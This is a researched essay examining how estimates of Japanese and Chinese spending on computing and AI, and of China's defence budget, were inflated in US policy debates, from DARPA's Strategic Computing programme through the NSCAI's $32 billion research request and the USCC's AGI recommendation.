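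Some of the loudest warnings came from researchers who could expect to receive the money. Michael Dertouzos, whose computer science laboratory at MIT had close ties to DARPA, recalled that when he learned of the Japanese plan, "I got on the horn and started screaming." Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said of Kahn's office, IPTO, that "the guys who ran IPTO were ourselves". The office sometimes rewrote university budgets in terms that Congress wanted to hear. The computer companies faced Japanese competition, but Cooper found them reluctant and indifferent.

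### Companies and European governments

The companies were less indifferent than Cooper thought. Early in 1982, partly in response to Dertouzos's warnings, William Norris of Control Data brought eighteen industry leaders together in Orlando, Florida. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in which competing firms would share long-range research on software, computer architecture, chip packaging and computer-aided design. Nineteen companies had joined when it opened in September 1983. Roland and Shiman report that many founding members were wary of government money because of the red tape. Companies also feared that joint research might break antitrust law, and in 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act, which protected such consortia and needed no appropriation.

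In Britain, a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom recommended a national programme in 1982, after British officials and researchers had heard the Japanese present their plans in Tokyo. The government launched the Alvey Programme the next year. In 1984 the European Community followed with ESPRIT, a programme of joint research by companies and universities in its member states. The computer makers ICL, Bull and Siemens also opened a joint research centre in Munich. These efforts were also a response to American companies, which worried European officials as much as Japan did.

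| Programme | Start | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 | ¥54 billion over 11 years |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983 | $1 billion over ten years, on top of existing budgets |
| MCC, American companies | 1983 | $300 million over eight years |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983 | £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public |
| ESPRIT, first phase, European Community | 1984 | 1.5 billion European currency units over five years, half of it public |

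Even at Ishikawa's exchange rate, the Japanese project cost less than half as much as Strategic Computing. Ishikawa counts only around 100 young engineers on the project, whereas DARPA planned to create about ten research communities of at least 100 people each, and five to ten more for applications. The comparison is inexact, since the Japanese manufacturers also did their own research and DARPA was also paying for military demonstrations. But these figures make it hard to argue that Japan was outspending the United States on this kind of computing once the American programme was under way.

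### What ICOT had built by 1992

By 1992, ICOT had built five models of what it called a parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's main computing society, calls the system the world's fastest and largest computer for processing knowledge, though it had few competitors. It ran at more than 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of the original target. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), a report from the US Office of Naval Research's Tokyo office, described a planned follow-on project, but MITI soon stopped funding large computer projects of this kind.

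The project fell far short of human intelligence, and its machines had almost no commercial market, partly because they used special processors designed for logic programs. During the ten years ICOT spent developing these processors, ordinary ones improved so quickly that standard workstations could run the same programs fast enough, as well as many other kinds of software.

ICOT also had trouble reconciling logic programming with parallel computing. A logic program normally tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries another. This is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so ICOT's main language, KL1, made each process commit to one rule and discard the alternatives. Programs ran well in parallel, but programmers now had to write the search for all possible answers themselves, which weakened the original case for using logic.

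Faster inference, even with 512 processors, did not solve the problem of getting knowledge into the machine. DARPA observed in its 1983 plan that the slowest part of building an expert system was getting the expert to put the knowledge into words and then writing it in a form the computer could use.

The American Strategic Computing programme also fell short, although it spent more than twice as much as Japan's on much the same technologies. Its plan called for expert systems with 30,000 rules, speech systems that understood 10,000 words, and computers with 1,000 processors. Roland and Shiman conclude that it had some remarkable technical successes but never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. The people who overestimated Japan had therefore misjudged AI itself, including their own programme's prospects.

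That mistake was partly excusable, because Japan really had started the project and its record in cars, consumer electronics and memory chips gave Americans good reason to take it seriously. But those successes were mostly in manufacturing, and some Americans said at the time that leading the world in computer science would take fundamental research. Feigenbaum and McCorduck forecast substantial success with more certainty than a schedule and a good industrial record could support. To that extent they inflated the threat, though less than Schlesinger did in his letter about Soviet cybernetics. Cooper is harder to judge. He apparently used a threat he did not find very serious, but the published plan contained no claim that Japan was about to win.

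### Whether the money was well spent

Defenders of the American response often argue that it did good whatever happened in Japan. Carl A. Miller wrote in a 1980s paper, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) later put online, that the Japanese "may have done a great service" because their projects had focused the world's attention on the need for faster progress in computing.

A fair amount of evidence supports this view. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that the growth of AI as a field had depended largely on public money, most of it from DARPA. Strategic Computing helped pay for early parallel computers and for training researchers, and its managers carried the more successful parts into a later programme for high-performance computing. DARPA officials said that DART, a logistics planner the US military used in the 1991 Gulf War, had by itself repaid thirty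 years of the agency's spending on AI. DART was certainly useful, but DARPA was estimating the value of its own work.

Reviewers of Roland and Shiman's history were less sure about the return on the spending. *ARPA and SCI* calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding during the same years, and wonders what the programme might have achieved if it had backed networking instead of AI. Almost any plan would probably have produced some useful computer science with the money, so the fair test is whether this plan did better than the alternatives, which nobody has shown.

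Even a very good return on the American programmes would not make the forecast about Japan accurate. DART helped to move American troops and equipment, and would have done so if ICOT had never existed. Nor did the American programmes prevent a Japanese victory. ICOT chose logic programming and special hardware before Strategic Computing existed, and the ordinary processors that overtook its machines owed much more to the market for personal computers and workstations than to those programmes. Roland and Shiman note that spending on research for the personal computer market alone eventually far exceeded DARPA's billion dollars, and that Kahn had not foreseen this.

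## The claim that China would spend $70 billion on AI

In 1982 Robert Kahn supported his request for new money at DARPA by claiming that Japan planned to outspend the United States five to one on AI. Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, gave a similar warning about China at an Air Force Association breakfast in Washington on 26 July 2018. She estimated that China's "total spending on artificial intelligence systems" had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, which would require growth of about 80% a year.

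Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that she gave the estimate to convey the scale of China's plan to lead the world in technology by 2030, which she called "a true moonshot". She did not publish her method or explain what she counted as an AI system. She had a professional interest in the subject, because her branch wanted AI to sort the data that its sensors and aircraft collected, but the press accounts of the speech do not mention a request for a specific sum.

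She told the audience to "go compare what we're spending to what China is spending," according to Pawlyk (2018) in the Military.com article *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence*. She did not say which American figure to use, and reporters chose different ones. Pawlyk wrote that the Pentagon was spending hundreds of millions on AI, but also cited an estimate by the research firm Govini that works out at about $2.4 billion for fiscal year 2017. The Next Web (2018) put American spending at "a couple billion". A year later, Dan Wood and Bradley Bowman in *The Hill* compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned to invest in AI and machine learning research in fiscal year 2020.

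That contrast was wrong in several ways. Jamieson was describing a whole country, while the $4 billion was for one government department. Her "systems" could have included a city's purchase of face-recognition cameras, but the Pentagon figure was for research and development. She had not said that the Chinese money was public, so a fair American total should have included spending by private companies. The $4 billion did not even cover all government research, because civilian agencies planned to spend nearly $1 billion more. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold 2019), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites the article as an example of how commentators confused her figure with public research spending.

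By the end of 2019, the $70 billion figure was well known in Washington. MIT Technology Review called its origin "something of a mystery" and wrote that it had helped make policymakers fear that the United States was badly losing an AI arms race. The Pentagon's planned AI research budget rose from about $1.4 billion in fiscal year 2019 to $4 billion in 2020, but the timing alone does not show that her forecast contributed to the increase.

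Jamieson had said "total spending", so the people who presented her figure as a government research budget made the clearest mistake. She shares some of the blame, because she invited a comparison without saying what to count as American spending. Without her evidence, it is impossible to judge whether her forecast was reasonable when she made it.

### How CSET arrived at a few billion dollars

Acharya and Arnold estimated how much the Chinese government spent on AI research and development in 2018. China publishes no such figure, so they took the finance ministry's totals for science and technology spending and estimated how much of each went to AI.

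Acharya and Arnold looked at grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of basic research. A keyword search found 1,268 grants related to AI, which made up 3.1% of the grant money. In the foundation's own figures for its main programme, AI's share was 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included. They settled on a range of 1 to 3% for basic research.

Most of Acharya and Arnold's total comes from applied research and experimental development. They estimated AI's share of this spending from the National Key R&D Programs, through which the government invites proposals for specific projects. They reviewed 40 calls for proposals, which described 594 projects, and counted 22 as AI under a strict rule that required an explicit reference to AI, intelligent systems or AI methods. A generous rule that let in robots and most things called "smart" raised the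 count to 85. The calls gave no budgets for individual projects, so Acharya and Arnold assumed that all the projects in a program got equal shares of its funding. This put AI at 3% of the funding under the strict rule and 13% under the generous one. They lowered the upper figure to 10%, partly because much of the money for robotics and "smart" infrastructure probably went on hardware.

The defence estimate is even weaker. The ministry's total for science and technology was 308.8 billion yuan ($44.8 billion) more than the sum of the items it listed. Following earlier scholars, Acharya and Arnold presumed that at least some of the difference was military. To get an upper limit, they treated all of it as military, which they considered highly unlikely, and assumed that 60% of it was research and development. They had no data on how the armed forces divided that money between technologies, so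 they assumed that AI received between 1% and 10%.

| Type of research | Chinese public spending, 2018 | Assumed AI share | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 billion yuan | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied and experimental development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Defence | up to 185 billion yuan | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| Total | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

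Acharya and Arnold attach "very low certainty" to the total and ask readers to treat it only as an order of magnitude. They warn against citing its components separately, since each was only an input to the sum. The low end of the estimate counts all the undisclosed money as military, so the true figure could be lower.

They are much more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year. Its government reported spending about $63 billion on research and development across all fields of science in 2018, less than the $70 billion claimed for AI alone. Adding all the presumed defence research would bring the total to about $90 billion, and AI would still have to account for more than three-quarters of it. Officials could have hidden some spending, but Beijing was pressing for higher research investment, which gave them more reason to exaggerate spending than to hide it.

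The American government planned to spend about $5 billion on AI in fiscal year 2020, so the two governments were probably spending amounts of the same order of magnitude. Acharya and Arnold do not make a more precise comparison because the years do not match and they did not study American spending in depth.

### From guidance-fund targets to actual investment

Some of the largest numbers in the debate came from guidance funds. By the end of 2018 China had more than a thousand of them, with combined targets of more than $1.7 trillion. Some targets were hard to believe. A fund in Hubei province aimed to raise 1 trillion yuan, about a third of the province's annual output, and Shanghai's AI fund opened in August 2019 with a tenth of its $15 billion target.

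Acharya and Arnold estimated how much of this money could have reached AI companies in 2018:

1. They picked out 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or on strategic and emerging technologies more broadly. The targets of these funds came to $628 billion.
2. Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, so the 48 funds probably managed at most $209 billion.
3. China's national "Big Fund" for semiconductors had invested about 20% of its capital each year, which was unusually fast. At that pace the 48 funds would have invested about $40 billion.
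4. They supposed that 5 to 20% of this went to AI, about twice the share they had found in the research programmes. The result was $2 billion to $8 billion.

Even with generous assumptions at each step, little more than 1% of the headline sum went into AI that year. The money also bought shares in companies, which could spend it on offices or marketing as well as research. These investments should be compared with American private investment in technology companies, which Acharya and Arnold expected to be larger. They add that fund managers often preferred established companies and industrial parks to risky start-ups.

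In February 2020 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published a second study, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020). It gives the example of Tianjin, whose city government had announced a $15 billion AI fund. Commentators compared the fund with US federal research budgets, although the money was not central government spending, was not an annual sum, was not intended mainly for research and had not yet been spent.

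Colvin and colleagues also give an upper limit for guidance-fund investment. Venture investors of all kinds put about $6 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2018, so the funds can't have invested more than that. Stanford HAI's later total of $184 billion for 2000 to 2023 is hard to reconcile with this limit, perhaps because the two counts define an AI company or an investment differently. Venture capital in 2017 was also about $6 billion, so Jamieson's $12 billion for that year is plausible as a national total.

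### Why IDA found only $138 million

Colvin and colleagues looked for Chinese spending that could fairly be compared with the American government's spending on civilian AI research. They required that the money come from the central government, go mainly to AI, go mainly to research and development, and be likely to materialize. For 2018 they identified $138 million: $32 million from the science foundation, $24 million from the key research programmes, and $82 million from a special AI "megaproject". Only the science foundation's money met all four conditions, and they call the total a lower bound.

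Much of the gap between this figure and CSET's comes from extrapolation. The foundation and the key programmes accounted for about a tenth of China's roughly $60 billion in public spending on civilian research. CSET assumed that the other nine-tenths devoted similar shares to AI. Colvin and colleagues declined to assume this, because the rest was harder to examine and because they had deliberately chosen programmes they knew included AI research.

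The two teams also disagreed about what counts as AI. IDA's keyword search of the key programmes found 61 projects, but after reading the descriptions, the analysts judged that only 11 were mainly about AI. Many of the others mentioned AI but had little or nothing to do with it. By this standard, AI received 0.7% of the programmes' money, compared with CSET's 3 to 13%. If CSET had used IDA's shares in its own calculation, its low estimate for civilian spending would have fallen from $1.7 billion to about $0.5 billion.

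IDA took its definition from the US government's accounts, which assign each project to a single category. For fiscal year 2020, those accounts showed $654 million for projects in the AI category and another $319 million for AI work inside projects in other categories, such as robotics. IDA's figure of $138 million for China leaves out the equivalent of that $319 million. Comparing it with the US total of $973 million to show that China was spending a seventh as much would therefore repeat the mistake made in *The Hill*, but would understate China's relative spending instead of overstating it.

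Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate China's total civilian AI research spending from public data. This is a sound reason not to treat CSET's range as a measurement, but it only slightly weakens CSET's main finding. The range of $2 billion to $8.4 billion is too wide to show which government was spending more, but it is enough to show that $70 billion was far too high for public research.

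Secret military work is the largest remaining gap. IDA excluded defence, and CSET inferred it from money missing from the finance ministry's list. Both studies could have missed AI research if the defence budget or state-owned arms companies also paid for it. The PLA's published purchase notices cover only part of what it buys. IDA also left out tax incentives, subsidies and the regular funding of public universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These omissions could add up to billions of dollars, but for the $70 billion claim to be true, a hidden programme would have had to exceed all the public research spending that China reported in 2018.

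### The $700 billion defence budget

Estimates of China's whole defence budget are disputed because of the same problems of definition. Beijing announced 1.67 trillion yuan for 2024, about $232 billion at market exchange rates, and most foreign analysts think it spends more. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, claimed in testimony to Congress in 2021 that Russian and Chinese spending was higher than American spending "if all the cards are put on the table". In 2023 Senator Dan Sullivan put the Chinese figure at close to $700 billion.

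In 2024 Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculated that China's 2022 military budget had the buying power of $711 billion. Newsweek's *'True Size' of China's Military Budget Could Match US Spending* reported that this was triple the official figure and nearly as much as the American budget of $742 billion. National Review's *China's Hidden Military Spending* called it consistent with an American intelligence estimate of about $700 billion. But according to Business Insider, Eaglen's report was an attempt to work out how the government might have reached that estimate. The agreement between the two numbers is therefore weak evidence for either.

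To get from $232 billion to $700 billion, analysts add items missing from the official budget and adjust for purchasing power. They make this adjustment because wages, food and building work are cheaper in China, so money buys more there than the exchange rate implies. In 2017 a dollar cost 6.8 yuan on the currency market, but 4.2 yuan bought as much, on average, in China as a dollar did in the United States. 100 billion yuan is therefore $14.7 billion at the market rate and $23.8 billion at the purchasing-power rate.

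In *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) object to using a single purchasing-power rate for an entire military, because soldiers' food is cheap in China but advanced engines and chips are not. The World Bank's price surveys gave a rate of 9.3 yuan to the dollar for machinery and equipment. At that rate, 100 billion yuan of equipment would count as $10.8 billion, less than at the market rate. Some of the high estimates used the economy-wide rate for weapons.

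Researchers also disagreed about wages. The economist Peter Robertson had used economic statistics to derive a rate of 1.2 yuan to the dollar for military labour. Fravel and colleagues instead compared sergeants' pay, about 7,300 yuan a month in China and $2,730 in the United States, and got a rate of 2.7 yuan, which cuts the apparent Chinese advantage by more than half. They also doubt that a two-year Chinese conscript does the same job as an American professional, so lower pay may partly reflect less experience.

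They also object that analysts often add China's paramilitary police, coast guard and payments to veterans to its official budget. The United States also keeps such costs outside the Pentagon's budget, including $369 billion for veterans and $14 billion for the Coast Guard in 2024. A 2020 Heritage Foundation study went further by removing research and development from the American budget and adding it to the Chinese one.

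Fravel and colleagues estimated China's 2024 defense spending at $471 billion, counting similar items for China and the United States and using separate rates for personnel, operations and equipment. This was 36 to 38% of the American total, which was between $1,229 billion and $1,319 billion depending on how much of the Department of Homeland Security they included. They repeated the calculation with newer World Bank prices in *China's Defense Spending* (2024) and got $474 billion. They also point out that a country spending $700 billion a year should have more modern aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than China has.

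Their percentage depends heavily on how veterans' costs are treated. Excluding veterans' pensions and support from the Chinese total and the Department of Veterans Affairs from the American one raises China's share to between 41 and 46%, which is still not close to parity. Including or excluding these costs can be justified. Good benefits help the American forces recruit and keep people, but care for someone who retired decades ago adds little to what those forces can do now.

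Robertson's own estimate was also well below parity. *The Military Rise of China* (Robertson 2023), which came out before Fravel and colleagues' article, put China's real defence budget at 59% of the American one. It also found that equipment spending had grown by 10% a year in real terms since 2010, which is a serious military development even if the total budget is below $700 billion. The published version (Robertson 2024) reported that overall growth had been slower than people thought.

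The Heritage Foundation continued to argue in 2025 that Beijing was hiding money. Its *China’s Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think* put true spending between $330 billion and $450 billion, but the lower figure is almost the same as the $333 billion total that Fravel and colleagues reached before any purchasing-power adjustment.

The Pentagon's view is similar. Air Force Times (2025) reported that the department's latest assessment described a "broad consensus" that the announced budget leaves out some defence spending. According to CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, the Pentagon thought in 2025 that the real figure might be 32 to 63% above the official one. That would put actual spending in 2024 at about $305 billion to $377 billion. In 2002 the department thought China might be spending as much as four times what it announced.

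Members of Congress responded with a bill on how to count Chinese and American defence spending. The June 2023 draft of the China Defense Spending Transparency Act would have included "military-civil fusion" only for China. The term covers commercial work with military uses, including AI and semiconductors. An AI laboratory at a Chinese technology company could therefore have added to China's total, while a similar American laboratory would have added nothing to the American total.

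### Chinese AI spending in 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates mostly cover capital spending, which goes to long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them, so they cannot be compared with CSET's figure for research spending in 2018.

| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | All AI capital spending in China | $84–98 billion | |
| Bank of America | The government's part of that total | up to $56 billion | |
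| Renmin University | AI investment by large Chinese technology and telecoms companies | about $69 billion | |
| Capital Group | All capital spending by major Chinese technology companies | $57 billion | $118 billion |
| Capital Group | All capital spending by major American technology companies | $425 billion | $791 billion |

Fintech News Hong Kong's *China’s AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025) and Tech Wire Asia reported the Bank of America numbers, which were a forecast issued during the year. If the government spent its full 400 billion yuan, companies would account for the other 200 billion to 300 billion. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports that researchers at Renmin University expected companies to invest 490 billion yuan. One likely reason the estimates conflict is that the state owns the three big telecoms operators, so analysts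 can count their spending as government or business. Adding the Renmin figure to Bank of America's government figure could count that spending twice.

Bank of America's forecast also gives a rough check on Jamieson's. It implied growth of up to 48% from 2024, which puts China's AI capital spending that year at about $66 billion. The two measures are not the same, since Jamieson's "total spending" may have included much besides capital. But if China invested about $66 billion in 2024, at the height of a worldwide rush to build data centres, it is very hard to believe that it spent $70 billion in 2020.

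Company accounts are firmer evidence than forecasts, although each covers only one firm and includes spending on things other than AI. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before. Much of the increase went into cloud computing. China's total investment fell in the first seven months of 2026, while investment in AI grew.

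The size of the American lead varies widely with the measure. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) cited a note by the Chinese investment bank CICC that put venture investment in AI in 2025 at $175 billion in the United States and $6 billion in China, a ratio of about 29 to 1. For large technology companies, the ratio was 6 to 1. Total private and state spending on AI "in recent years", a period the article does not define, was $563 billion in the United States and $165 billion in China, or 3.4 to 1. The gap is narrowest with state money included because the Chinese government funds a larger share of its country's AI.

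China's government may well spend more on AI than American governments do. Recorded Future, a security research company, judged in 2025 that government-led AI funding in China likely exceeded that of American federal and state governments combined. Bank of America's $56 billion estimate, if roughly right, supports this. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* cites Brookings data showing about $7.2 billion in federal AI contracts through March 2026, though contracts are not directly comparable to capital spending. An advocate can therefore truthfully say that China's government probably spends more on AI than the U.S. government does, but this would mislead an audience that takes it to mean China spends more in total.

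Large announcements are still easy to misread. On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a five-year, 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for a national network of data centres. The research firm Trivium China (2026) replied that officials had given the same figure in January 2025 as the total investment they expected new guidelines to bring about. If so, the sum was neither new nor a promise of government money. It comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were on course to spend $760 billion in 2026. China also launched a 60 billion yuan national AI fund in 2025, but it may take years to invest its capital, as guidance funds usually do.

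All these dollar figures use market exchange rates, which probably understate how much construction and engineering labor Chinese companies get for their money. The figures are a better guide to the cost of advanced chips, which China still partly imports. Applying the economy-wide adjustment for China's lower prices to all the spending would raise Bank of America's $98 billion to about $157 billion, but it would wrongly assume that the price gap for processors is as large as the gap for meals or haircuts. Even that inflated total would be well under half of what the major American technology companies invested in the same year.

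## Two US commissions that asked Congress for AI money

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up, asked for $32 billion a year for American civilian AI research. CSET and IDA had published their estimates of Chinese AI research spending a little over a year earlier. The request was almost four times the top of CSET's range for the Chinese government's total spending on AI research in 2018, including defence. The NSCAI presumably knew of this range, since one of its members, Jason Matheny, was CSET's founding director, but it did not derive its request from any figure for Chinese spending.

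In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made a more ambitious request with less to support it. Its first recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental tasks. The commission did not say what the program would cost.

### The NSCAI's claim about China

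Congress created the NSCAI in a 2018 defence law. According to The Washington Times (2021), members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair.

NSCAI wrote in the executive summary of its *Final Report* that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader in the next decade "if current trends do not change". The claim is about what China could do, and the condition makes it very hard to refute, because if China is still behind in 2031, the commission's defenders can say that the trends changed.

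The commission's chair and vice chair, Schmidt and Work, were blunter in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, calling China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". Yet the commission's detailed plan for research funding, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), opens by stating that the United States remains the world's AI leader. Both can be true, since a country can lead overall and still have an equal in an area such as face recognition. But Schmidt and Work did not list the areas or applications, so nobody could check their claim.

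Journalists' accounts differed. NTD, a broadcaster hostile to the Chinese government, reported a warning that China would overtake America within ten years if left unchecked, turning a statement about China's potential into a forecast. Hudson (2021) wrote in *NSCAI Commissioners on the Importance of AI* that the United States had a "slim lead".

In the summary and the letter, the commission supported its claim with China's plans, resources and progress, its declared ambition to lead, and its use of AI for surveillance, but did not measure the gap between the two countries. The evidence in its chapter on research funding was more exact, but almost all of it concerned the United States. NSCAI cited a study that found that 131 AI professors had left American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, and that 90 more had taken a second affiliation. In 2019, 57% of new North American PhDs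 in AI went to companies. Federal spending on research of all kinds had fallen from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.61% in 2017.

These figures support the commission's argument that American universities were losing ground to companies. They are much weaker evidence that the United States was losing ground to China, because a professor who moves from Stanford to Google is still doing AI research in the United States.

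### How the commission got to $32 billion

The commission proposed doubling government spending on civilian AI research every year, from roughly $1 billion in fiscal year 2020 to $32 billion in fiscal year 2026. That increase takes five doublings, so annual doubling from 2020 would have reached $32 billion in 2025. The commission probably meant the doubling to begin in fiscal year 2022, the first budget that Congress could still shape when the report came out.

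The one reason it gave for aiming that high was that the sum would bring federal spending on AI close to federal spending on biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health had received $41 billion in 2020. This argument compares one American budget with another, so its strength doesn't depend on whether China does any AI research.

The commission did not reach its total by adding up the costs of particular projects either. It asked for $200 million a year for three years for 30 more university-based AI institutes, about $125 million a year for five-year awards to up to 100 leading researchers, and funding for team awards that would grow to $250 million a year. Together these come to less than $600 million a year. The commission also proposed a National Technology Foundation with an eventual budget of $20 billion a year, but AI was only one of the eight fields it would support.

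Universities might have struggled to spend the money well. The commission presented evidence that they could not keep the AI professors they had, yet it proposed that research budgets grow thirty-two-fold in about five years. It also asked for large sums for fellowships, which would have helped, but training a researcher takes years.

*AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) reports that the NSCAI wanted the Pentagon's AI research budget to reach $8 billion a year by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion. That baseline is far below the $4 billion that commentators had compared with Jamieson's $70 billion, so the figure depends on what one counts as AI. The civilian and defence targets add up to the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment". They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow, and separately suggested "perhaps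 $35 billion" to revive American chip manufacturing.

NSCAI made it easy for Congress to act. It supplied draft legislation and draft executive orders, included a table of funding recommendations in its appendices, and specified which agencies should get the money and in which years.

### The members' interests

Four of the commission's 15 members worked for companies that sold cloud computing. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had competed for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The commission recommended a national research infrastructure that would include cloud computing, and it wanted federal agencies to create markets for AI by buying more of it.

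Most of the criticism was about Schmidt. He left the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019, some months after the commission started work, and remained a large shareholder. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule, and a spokesperson said he had followed all of them.

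The commission was also slow to open its own records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for access, and a federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 he ruled that it had to hold open meetings as well.

Schmidt and Work treated the business members' experience as a strength. They wrote that these members were the most frustrated by the government's slow progress because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI. This is a reasonable defence of the commission's membership, because companies employed many of the leading experts, and a commission without any of them would have known less about what AI could do and what it cost.

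The other defence, that members disclosed their interests, is only partly convincing because outside advisers to the US government usually file their financial disclosures confidentially. Ethics officials may have known what Schmidt owned, but a member of Congress reading his recommendations would not have.

However, the report did not only serve the cloud companies' interests. The commission complained that AI development was concentrated in too few firms, that large technology companies bought start-ups before they could grow much, and that commercial agendas were shaping the field's future. It also asked private firms to donate $1 billion over five years for AI research and training. Much of the $32 billion would have gone to universities and national laboratories, although they would have spent some of it on cloud computing. Commission members from universities and research institutes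 had an interest in that money too, but critics mentioned this much less often.

The calculation behind the $32 billion figure is in the published plan, and it is arbitrary regardless of what investments the people who wrote it held.

### What Congress authorized and what it paid for

The commission had some success before its final report. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress* noted that the latest defence policy law already contained several of the commission's recommendations. That law, enacted by Congress on 1 January 2021, included the National AI Initiative Act, which authorized $868 million for AI at the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2021, rising to $1.06 billion in 2025, and $200 million at the Energy Department, rising to $262 million. According to Peterson, Congress also provided the money by letting the science foundation spend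 up to the authorized amount in fiscal 2021, twice what it had spent on AI in 2019.

The final report's targets were so much larger than these modest increases that they look like a different kind of programme, and Congress did not adopt them. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* put civilian AI research spending at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, when the commission's plan called for $16 billion. Spending had more than tripled since 2020 but was still only about a fifth of the target. It is hard to say how much of the growth the commission caused, because Congress was already raising these budgets and agencies may have started labelling more of their work as AI.

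| Request | What the NSCAI wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | $16 billion in 2025, $32 billion in 2026 | About $3.3 billion in 2025 |
| Defence AI research | $8 billion a year by 2025 | The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2025 |
| National Technology Foundation | A new agency with $20 billion a year | A new directorate at the National Science Foundation, authorized at $20 billion over five years |
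| Chip manufacturing | Perhaps $35 billion | $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies |

The last two results came from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act funded the chip subsidies directly but only authorized the directorate's $20 billion, and later appropriations fell well short of that amount. The subsidies exceeded the NSCAI's suggestion, but the commission was only partly responsible for them. Congress had authorized a chip programme before the commission's final report appeared, and a worldwide chip shortage was by then stopping car factories. The commission also helped at an early stage with the act's science provisions, which grew out of a bill that Senator Chuck Schumer first discussed at a conference the commission hosted in 2019.

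In 2021 Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue the commission's work. In a paper calling for more civilian research money, SCSP (2024) complained that spending fell far short of the $32 billion target and that this gap threatened America's technological dominance. The NSCAI had reached that target three years earlier by doubling a small number five times.

American companies stayed ahead with far less federal research money than the commission thought necessary. CSIS puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. It argues that this money cannot replace public research, because companies tend to underinvest in early work that benefits everyone, such as making AI systems easier to interpret. That is a good argument for a larger research budget, and it does not depend on any estimate of Chinese progress.

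Most of the money did not arrive, so nobody can credit the $32 billion programme with keeping China from overtaking the United States. But the commission also recommended restricting sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in coordination with allies, and the United States imposed broad export controls in October 2022. If China is still behind in 2031, those controls may be part of the reason. By 2026 American models still led in most comparisons, though only narrowly in some, so the commission was right to expect serious competition. It is too early to judge its forecast.

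### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress set up the USCC in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All twelve members voted for the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which listed the AGI programme first among its 32 recommendations.

The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with "associated funding". It also asked Congress to direct the defence secretary to assign a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system for filling defence orders, to items that AI developers need. Suppliers of chips or electrical transformers would then have to serve the AGI project before their other customers. The recommendation did not specify a sum, timetable or lead agency.

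It was also unclear what the project was supposed to build. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in all cognitive domains, and then said they would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. An AI system that equalled an average accountant, lawyer and chemist would meet the first half of that definition but not the second. The commission seems to have revised the wording of the second half late, because the version Burgan quoted on MeriTalk said AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds.

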